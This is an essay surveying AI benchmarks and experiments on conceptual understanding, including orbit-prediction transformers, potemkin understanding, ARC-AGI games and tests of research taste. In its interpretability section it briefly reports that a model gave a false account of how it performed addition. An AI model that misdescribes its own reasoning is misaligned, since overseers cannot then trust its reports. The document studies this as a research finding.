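Another approach avoids text altogether. If researchers train a network from scratch on numbers that obey some law, it can't have read about the law anywhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary orbits. They wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits in millions of solar systems ends up with something equivalent to Newton's law of gravity, or only with a very good tide table. (张 dates this work to July 2026, but it appeared at a conference in July 2025.)

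They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. The network's $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

Accuracy alone can't show what the network has learned, so Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way and not another when the data would allow both. The probe works like this:

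1. List the facts that determine a planet's future in Newton's theory, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the state.
2. Invent 100 small tasks, in each of which the correct answer is a different simple function of the state.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on a few examples from one task and record its guesses for orbits outside those examples. Repeat this for every task.
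4. Take pairs of orbits at particular moments and measure how closely the guesses for them agree across the tasks.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a model that receives the state directly.

In the orbit experiment, the agreement between two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\hat m_D(x)$ is the guess for $x$ after training on task $D$. The value is zero if the guesses always match, and it becomes more negative as they move apart. With so few examples to go on, the network has to fall back on its own sense of which situations are alike. If it thinks in terms of Newton's state, two planets in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer on every task. They didn't. The network often treated very different states alike and similar states differently.

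Vafa and colleagues also tested the force of gravity directly. They trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Then they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five different samples they got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

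$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law, $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, every time.

This is the best experimental evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee explanation, but the training task never required an explanation. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and Kepler had described those ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The data included none of the cases where Newton's theory has an advantage, such as planets disturbing each other's orbits, tides, and falling apples.

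The network was also at a disadvantage in the force test because, unlike the oracle, it wasn't given the planets' masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit. In principle the network could have inferred the mass from how far the planet moves its sun, though it saw positions rounded to about one-seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about a third of that. The missing masses can't account for the whole failure, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions. But the formula search always returns something, even for noise, so the five strange formulas aren't necessarily theories the network had formed.

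The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves learned to choose legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues then trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. They had apparently learned only what they needed to know about the board to predict the next move. Networks that did better on the probe also did better on new questions about the board.

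### Turning Kepler into Newton

Seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reported in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer could arrive at Newton's forces after three fairly simple changes.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how the original network represented position. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from the training data which bins were close together. It never learned this very well. The best linear estimate of position from its internal map had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is a serious problem for calculating a force that depends on distance. Using more bins makes the problem worse. In a simpler experiment with waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by giving the network the coordinates as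 ordinary numbers.

Small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions to make the next ones. The researchers therefore added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

The last change was to let the network see only the most recent positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position of a planet is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)+\vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

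The first two terms carry the planet forward in a straight line at its present speed. The last term corrects for its acceleration $\vec a$, which comes from gravity. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it. With only the last couple of positions, it has to work out the acceleration from where the planet is, which requires something like the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues found that networks learned Kepler's ellipses when given long contexts and Newton's forces when given short ones.

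This makes it hard to read the original failure as a limit on neural networks. The missing idea was about training, like those behind earlier advances in AI, and it took months to find. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and could keep adjusting the design until the model learned it. They also simplified the orbits by giving every sun the same mass. Their result wouldn't count under the strict Einstein test, because the committee chooses the discovery only after the developers have submitted their design. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions help. Short contexts are a reasonable guess in physics, where the present state usually determines what happens next, but a bad one for a detective story, where early clues matter much later.

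Their network also couldn't describe what it had found. People looked for forces inside it because they already knew about forces. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether language models could put a hidden pattern into words. Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about its experiment with an unnamed function. The models defined the function with no examples in the prompt, and they could often compute its inverse too. In another test, the training examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris.

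The models had to combine evidence from many separate training examples, so they were doing more than recalling a sentence. But Benson-Tilsen's objection also applies to Paris, since the models already had that concept. The method was also unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. Treutlein's models could state a rule made of familiar concepts. The network that Liu and colleagues trained formed a concept that nobody had given it, but couldn't state it. Einstein had to form a new concept and state it, and neither experiment shows a system doing both.

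According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the original orbit study, thinks AI models can't yet infer general laws from sparse data. He suggests judging them on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accuracy. An ellipse and a law of gravity predict the orbits equally well, but the law covers far more, so these criteria would help tell them apart. He also thinks a model would need to combine human knowledge, real-world data and an understanding of how to work with mathematical objects, of which the orbit network had only the data.

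### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with easier questions than general relativity. Testers should first check whether the model can solve textbook exercises from 1911, and then whether it can make some of the minor discoveries of 1912. If it fails the exercises, there's no point in going on. It would also help to test a modern twin, a model of the same size trained on text that covers relativity. If the twin can't explain relativity, nobody should expect the historical model to invent it.

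The model would also need to be trained on what Einstein read. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mostly or entirely on English text, but much of the important physics of the time was in German, including Einstein's papers. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. Some of the books in the training text will also have covered science, but probably not the latest arguments about the electrodynamics of moving bodies.

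Size is harder to fix. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Today's full-size models are far more capable and have solved open problems in mathematics. Some of the difference comes from reinforcement learning on hard problems, whereas Talkie's later training mainly taught it to hold a conversation. Developers could try to make up for this by training on problems from the period, such as the nineteenth-century Cambridge mathematics examinations, which were notoriously difficult and have known answers.

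The model should also have to choose which answer to submit, and the testers should report how many attempts it made. If a model produces 10,000 theories of gravity and a physicist who knows relativity picks out the right one, the physicist has done the evaluation that Sutton says generative AI lacks.

A later cutoff would solve several of these problems. There is much more text from recent decades, and almost none of it needs scanning. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Every full-size model also has a knowledge cutoff, so testers can ask it to make discoveries that people made afterwards. But they can only use discoveries from the months since the cutoff, and physicists seldom discover anything like general relativity.

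## Tests of understanding on unfamiliar tasks

Most of what people understand is more ordinary than general relativity, and ordinary concepts are much easier to test. Take leap years. Many people can recite the rule that every fourth year has an extra day, except for century years that don't divide by 400. A model that recites it may only have memorised the sentence, so a tester has to ask for something else. A new instance is the simplest option, such as whether 2900 will be a leap year. (It won't.)

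A harder test is to apply the idea to an unfamiliar case. Suppose a planet takes 200.2 of its own days to orbit its sun. Its calendar needs an extra day every five years, but the rule about years divisible by 4, 100 and 400 doesn't help to find that answer. You have to know that leap years exist because a year isn't a whole number of days. A tester can also check for consistency. Someone who recites the rule and then lists 1900 as a leap year has contradicted themselves, whatever they have read.

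People fail these tests too. Many people who know the rule would still get the planet question wrong, so a model's score means little without human scores on the same questions.

### Defining a concept and using it

The best-known test of consistency is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the orbit experiment. They began by asking why exams work on people. An examiner can't check every use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions will catch most misunderstandings. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues call a false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine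 the Great.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and acknowledges this when asked.

The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example, and to edit one. The potemkin rates, which measure failure on these tasks, were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for each of the other two. Because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for judging so that 1 would equal guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 28% of the examples.

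The comparison with people rests more on assumption than on data. It is not rare for students to define confirmation bias in an exam and then fail to spot it in a newspaper column, and it would help to know their potemkin rate.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. In another part of the study, a model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. This suggests that some of the problem was already disappearing. But reasoning models showed no such advantage in a different test, in which models graded their own answers to follow-up questions.

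### Looking for concepts inside the network

A model that defines a rule correctly and then breaks it may be using two unconnected mechanisms, one to state the rule and one to apply it, where a person would use a single concept for both. Interpretability researchers try to check this by examining the network's internal activity.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model activated an internal pattern for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had a separate representation of the state, not just a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the later step could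 use whichever state it received.

The researchers found something similar in arithmetic. A pattern that handles sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in plain addition and also in text that never mentions a sum, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is transfer, at least on a small scale. But when asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, which isn't what it had done. It could add correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how, which is the reverse of a potemkin. The researchers' methods gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

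The best evidence on the other side comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two tiny networks that draw almost the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among random variations, with no particular goal. The second learned to copy the finished skull by ordinary training. When the researchers varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, the skull's mouth opened and closed or an eye winked, whereas doing so in the trained network just smeared the picture. They call the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation" because the information about one feature is scattered and mixed up with everything else.

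In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) take this to mean that creativity depends on how a system acquired its knowledge. One skull image is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The second network saw only that picture, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to treat the mouth as a separate thing. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls, some with open mouths, would have had such a reason. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models. The Texas experiment gives reason to doubt the strongest form of that hypothesis, though a model could easily have tidy concepts for American states and fractured ones for subjects it has seen less of.

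### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet's ARC puzzles test what a system can do without examining how it works inside. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Budd and Scarfe object that a system could do well by this measure and still lack anything we would recognise as understanding. The definition does have the advantage of leading to tests anyone can run.

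In one of the original puzzles, the grids contain green squares on a black background, and the solver has to work out from examples which black squares turn yellow. The rule that fits all the examples is that a black square turns yellow if you can't get from it to the edge of the grid, moving up, down, left or right, without crossing green. In the first example, the green squares form two small overlapping diamonds, and the black square in the middle of each turns yellow. This also fits a simpler rule, that a black square turns yellow when it has green on all four sides. A later example rules that out, because a larger outline encloses several black squares and they all turn yellow, including those with black neighbours. The rule can't be to fill in every outline either, because an outline with a gap in it stays black inside. The solver then has to apply the rule to a bigger grid with new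 shapes and get every square right.

A child can do this knowing only the difference between inside and outside, but for years AI systems mostly couldn't. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the test, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Over the next few years the largest language models grew more than 10,000-fold, yet by early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%. The 2024 competition raised it to 55.5%, shortly before o3 scored much higher.

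The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder to find, often by combining several. Its designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In that year's competition, where entries have to run on limited hardware, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams exceeded 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

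*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model each write and test a program that might transform the examples correctly. Another agent inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, which suggests that the score came from engineering and not from finding one deep idea that had been missing.

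At the other extreme, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small can't have much general intelligence, so part of the test must reward a narrower skill. Practice also helps, and the leading teams of 2025 had trained their models on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Anyone can generate more puzzles of a known type, and once a model has trained on enough of them, a new one is no longer very unfamiliar.

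### Games without instructions

The third version removes the examples. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched it in March 2026 with hundreds of small games made by human designers. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves. Nobody tells the player which squares are objects, what the moves do or how to win. Wasted moves lower the score, which compares the number of moves with a human baseline.

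ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than the baseline. The average person wouldn't score 100%, since the baseline excludes people who gave up, and about half of those who finished took more moves.

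AI scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

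The two columns differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI investigated because it was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the two problems OpenAI found. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

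In September, after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) objected in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. That distinction is reasonable, and keeping the model's reasoning is a general setting. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is still useful for testing whether a model knows what is worth writing down, and even with that harness the best score rose from under 1% to 81% in less than nine months.

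ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would need far more exploration than people even after it learned to win. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a coloured mechanism, and used it to plan its moves. It had worked out a rule that nobody had told it, stated the rule and then used it, which is about as much evidence of understanding as a test of this kind can show.

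Zeng and colleagues had got close to this result earlier, with weaker models. Their harness makes the model behave like a physicist: it writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, scored 95.35% in theirs. (They reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which flatters the figure a little.)

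This is close to Popper's method of guessing and criticising, and in July people had to supply it. Someone who believes that builders must understand intelligence first could fairly cite that result. By September, though, Astra was building its own models of the games without being told to, and a general-purpose harness was enough. Chess and speech recognition followed the same course.

### Learning over a working day

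The games are short, and the model's weights stay fixed while it plays. A common complaint is that such a system can't learn on the job, and Byrnes made the most careful version of it. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, measures how far this is true.

The researchers gave AI agents 134 tasks in areas such as scientific data analysis, large software projects, computer-checked proofs and complex video games. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average. Each agent had at least 12 hours per task. For feedback, it could run its own tests without limit and submit work to a separate judge, which scored the work against hidden criteria. Five models attempted every task three times.

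Progress on single tasks was erratic, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all the tasks, it followed a smooth curve,

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the best score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the agent is heading for, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how sudden the rise is. If $t_{\text{mid}}$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent reaches half its ceiling after 4 hours, three-quarters after 12 and nine-tenths after 36. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours accurately predicted the rest of the 12.

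The curve alone doesn't prove that the agents were learning, because a best score can only go up, even if an agent tries things at random. A comparison in the same study is more convincing. Agents that continued from their own earlier work did better than agents that spent the time on fresh starts, so they must have been using what they had learned. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of learning doubled about every three months, though that trend covers less than a year.

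Language models can therefore do some learning on the job. But EdgeBench doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower claim, which is that they can't keep building new concepts on top of one another for weeks. Most of its tasks are hard problems in established fields already covered in the models' training data, and a judge always gave the models feedback on their progress.

### What a picture implies

EdgeBench leaves out tasks that depend on vision because poor vision is hard to tell apart from poor learning. The largest remaining gap among the tests here is in vision. In October 2026 the companies Elorian and Scale AI released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show. One question shows a bookcase and asks whether more books would fit. Another shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains are bearing the weight. Others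 ask what happened just before the scene, or what somebody in it can see from where they are standing.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 476* that people answered 93.1% correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, scored 25.5%.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more interested in how well the models did. Many researchers had expected this sort of reasoning to need a different kind of AI, built around an explicit model of three-dimensional space, but general-purpose language models now answer half the questions correctly without one. Still, a 40-point gap on questions that most people find easy is the best current support for the claim that the models are missing an ability.

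It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from poor conceptual understanding. The two most common mistakes were missing a detail that decides the answer (21% of failures) and misidentifying an object or person (20%). A model that fails to detect that the chains hang slack may still be able to infer what slack chains imply. More than half of the failures had other causes, and some of those were probably failures to draw the inference.

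### Wrong answers and wrong questions

Models sometimes lose marks because the test is flawed. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that six widely used physics tests had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). In the other cases, the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was mistaken or the grader rejected correct work.

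On one of these tests, CritPt, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94.4% after the corrections. This overstates the change because the researchers kept only 54 of the problems and, for the new score, counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score about 94% that way.

The finding that under 5% of the supposed errors were real is more important, and the same pattern should appear in other tests. If one reference answer in ten is wrong, a weak model will still fail mostly through ignorance, but a model that understands everything will score 90%, and all of its failures will come from the wrong reference answers. As models improve, errors in the test therefore account for a growing share of their failures. A high human score shows that few of the questions are bad. People get 93.1% on Humanity's Sixth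 Sense, so bad questions can explain only a small part of the models' 46% failure rate.

John Sous of Yale, who worked on the re-grading, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He is less sure about the earlier stage, which he calls "very artistic", when a physicist has to build a model to explain something confusing. All the physics tests start after someone else has completed that stage.

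### How long the gaps last

A performance gap on unfamiliar tasks is evidence that AI systems lack conceptual understanding if lost notes, poor visual perception and grading errors can't explain it. But the gap is relevant to timelines only if it persists while everything else improves.

Slow progress on a test can be good evidence that AI systems lack something but very poor evidence about when someone will find it. On the first ARC test, the best score rose by only 14 points in about four years leading up to early 2024. At that rate, human-level scores were about 15 years away, but o3, which was trained in a new way, reached them in December 2024.

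Scores on the third test were near perfect less than six months after its launch. Companies were trying to beat it, so the speed is less representative of progress in general. But if the games had required an ability that only a deep new idea could provide, six months of effort shouldn't have been enough. Alternatively, a system might be able to win the games without the ability that matters, as Hofstadter warned about the Winograd schemas. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

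Each version of ARC has also concentrated on what the models of the time did badly, so there will always be a gap in the newest one. The foundation hopes to launch a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. These tasks would come much closer to testing what Deutsch and Zahavy think is missing. Low scores in the first few months would be unsurprising, but low scores two or three generations of models later would considerably strengthen the case for a long timeline.

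## Whether AI can supply the missing ideas about AI

If AGI needs a new idea, an AI system might think of it before any person does. Even a system that never thought of it could help people find it by testing their suggestions faster than they can. So a missing idea would delay AGI less if AI can do both the coding and the conceptual part of AI research. Researchers call the conceptual skill "research taste", and several groups have recently tried to measure it.

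### Why taste is worth computing power

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose a team has thirty ideas for building a language model that keeps learning after training, but only enough chips to test ten of them this month. Any competent engineer can code the tests, but it takes taste to pick the right ten and to know whether a small gain means anything.

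*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) separates strategic taste, which is choosing a research direction, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. A conceptual bottleneck would mostly call for strategic taste, since somebody has to notice that the whole field is pursuing the wrong direction.

Taste multiplies the value of a fixed amount of computing power. If a team has a computing budget $C$, each experiment costs $c$, and a fraction $p$ of its experiments turn out to be useful, it can expect

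$$N=\frac{C}{c}\,p$$

useful results. Doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. This could be worth a great deal, because media reports cited in Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went on experiments. There are limits, since $p$ can't exceed 1, and some ideas only show their value in experiments that are expensive however well someone chooses them.

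### Experiments with a score

The most direct measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight AI research tasks from the company P-Zero Research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret but published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is its prediction error on clean text, averaged over the languages. The pool contains about a hundred times more Chinese than Zulu, so the researcher has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

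The model under test describes an experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding model and compute budget but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for the models.

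The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4 (2023) had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest so far, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

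The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of her final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that scores about 5% higher than her at every point would match her final score after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. Saving that time is valuable, but if the field is missing an idea, it matters more whether a model can reach results the expert wouldn't have, and the slower trend is the better guide to that.

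Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' work. They had a language model with web access sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying a part, and inventing one. It found no inventions among these or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A test in which experienced researchers invent nothing can't show that models are unable to invent. The bar for invention was also high enough that the transformer might have counted as composed or modified, because its main ingredient, attention, had appeared in translation networks three years earlier. Some of what people later call a new paradigm may look like recombination at first.

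The models' one clear weakness was checking whether an improvement was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

### Judgements without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested a different skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

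The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and almost all the other models' results could be explained by chance.

The human figure depends heavily on the filtering. Before the discussions, and with every level of confidence included, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The comparison also favours the researchers because, unlike the models, they had discussed the proposals.

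Some of Fable 5's errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. That is worse than guessing, although 18 pairs is a very small sample. Baig and colleagues found that models gave proposals too much credit for answering their questions well, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. This bias should be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

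A bigger problem is that the test scores models on how well they agree with experienced researchers, so it can't show whether a model can see what those researchers miss. A panel of AI researchers in 1975 would probably have given a proposal about backpropagation a low score, and a model that agreed with them would have done well on the test.

*TastyBench* ranked papers by citations instead of opinions. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and measured how quickly each collected citations over the next 15 months. Models read descriptions of two projects at a time, without the results, and recommended one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at picking the paper that collected citations faster.

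Citations are a weak proxy for taste, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge. A paper may collect them because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power. The sample contained only published successes, so it couldn't show whether a model recognises a dead end. Nobody measured how well people do, either. Counting early citations also favours methods that others can use straight away over ideas like backpropagation, which took 16 years to catch on.

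A newer benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has a similar bias. It had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would have counted against the models. The models matched the broad directions of the published work fairly well but its concrete approaches much less.

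### Deciding how and deciding what

The TasteVal and TASTE results seem to conflict, even for the same model. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as chance on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it had a multiplier of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85), roughly level with the best experts.

Unlike TASTE, TasteVal uses experiments with measurable outcomes, so a model that starts with a bad idea gets results within hours and can try something else. In TASTE, a model has to judge a proposal once, from a description, and nobody finds out whether the research would have worked. Reinforcement learning has mostly used problems with checkable answers, so it isn't surprising that models are better at tasks like TasteVal's.

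Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this explanation by hiding the scoring method on those four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts had been given the score. In nearly every run the models built their own test to replace the missing one, as researchers have to do in a new field. But the tests Opus 4.5 built often predicted the real score poorly.

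The study also tested foresight by having models predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from its description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Prediction has improved steadily, while the compute multiplier accelerated suddenly. This suggests that much of the recent gain came from reacting well to results rather than from knowing in advance what would work.

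The same pattern shows up in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals blind with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the models released since January 2026 have come out ahead. These newer models' research questions still mostly lost to his, but the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to win.

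METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had models do a task closer to AI research, designing new AI evaluations. This was one of the tasks that depend on judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This is better evidence of a real weakness than a low score on TASTE, because the researchers were judging something they might have used in their own work.

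Models have therefore become good at deciding how to answer a question but seem much worse at deciding which question to ask. TasteVal doesn't test whether they can choose a question, because it gives them the problem.

### What AI companies report

AI companies can see how much their own research has sped up, but their reports differ. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress much. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time, getting the code instantly makes the project only a third faster.

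On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. It often suggests a runaway process in which each AI system builds a better one.

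Both statements may be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays the same. But the October report is better evidence because it was based on the company's internal measurements, while the interview remark was general and included no estimate of how much faster anything went.

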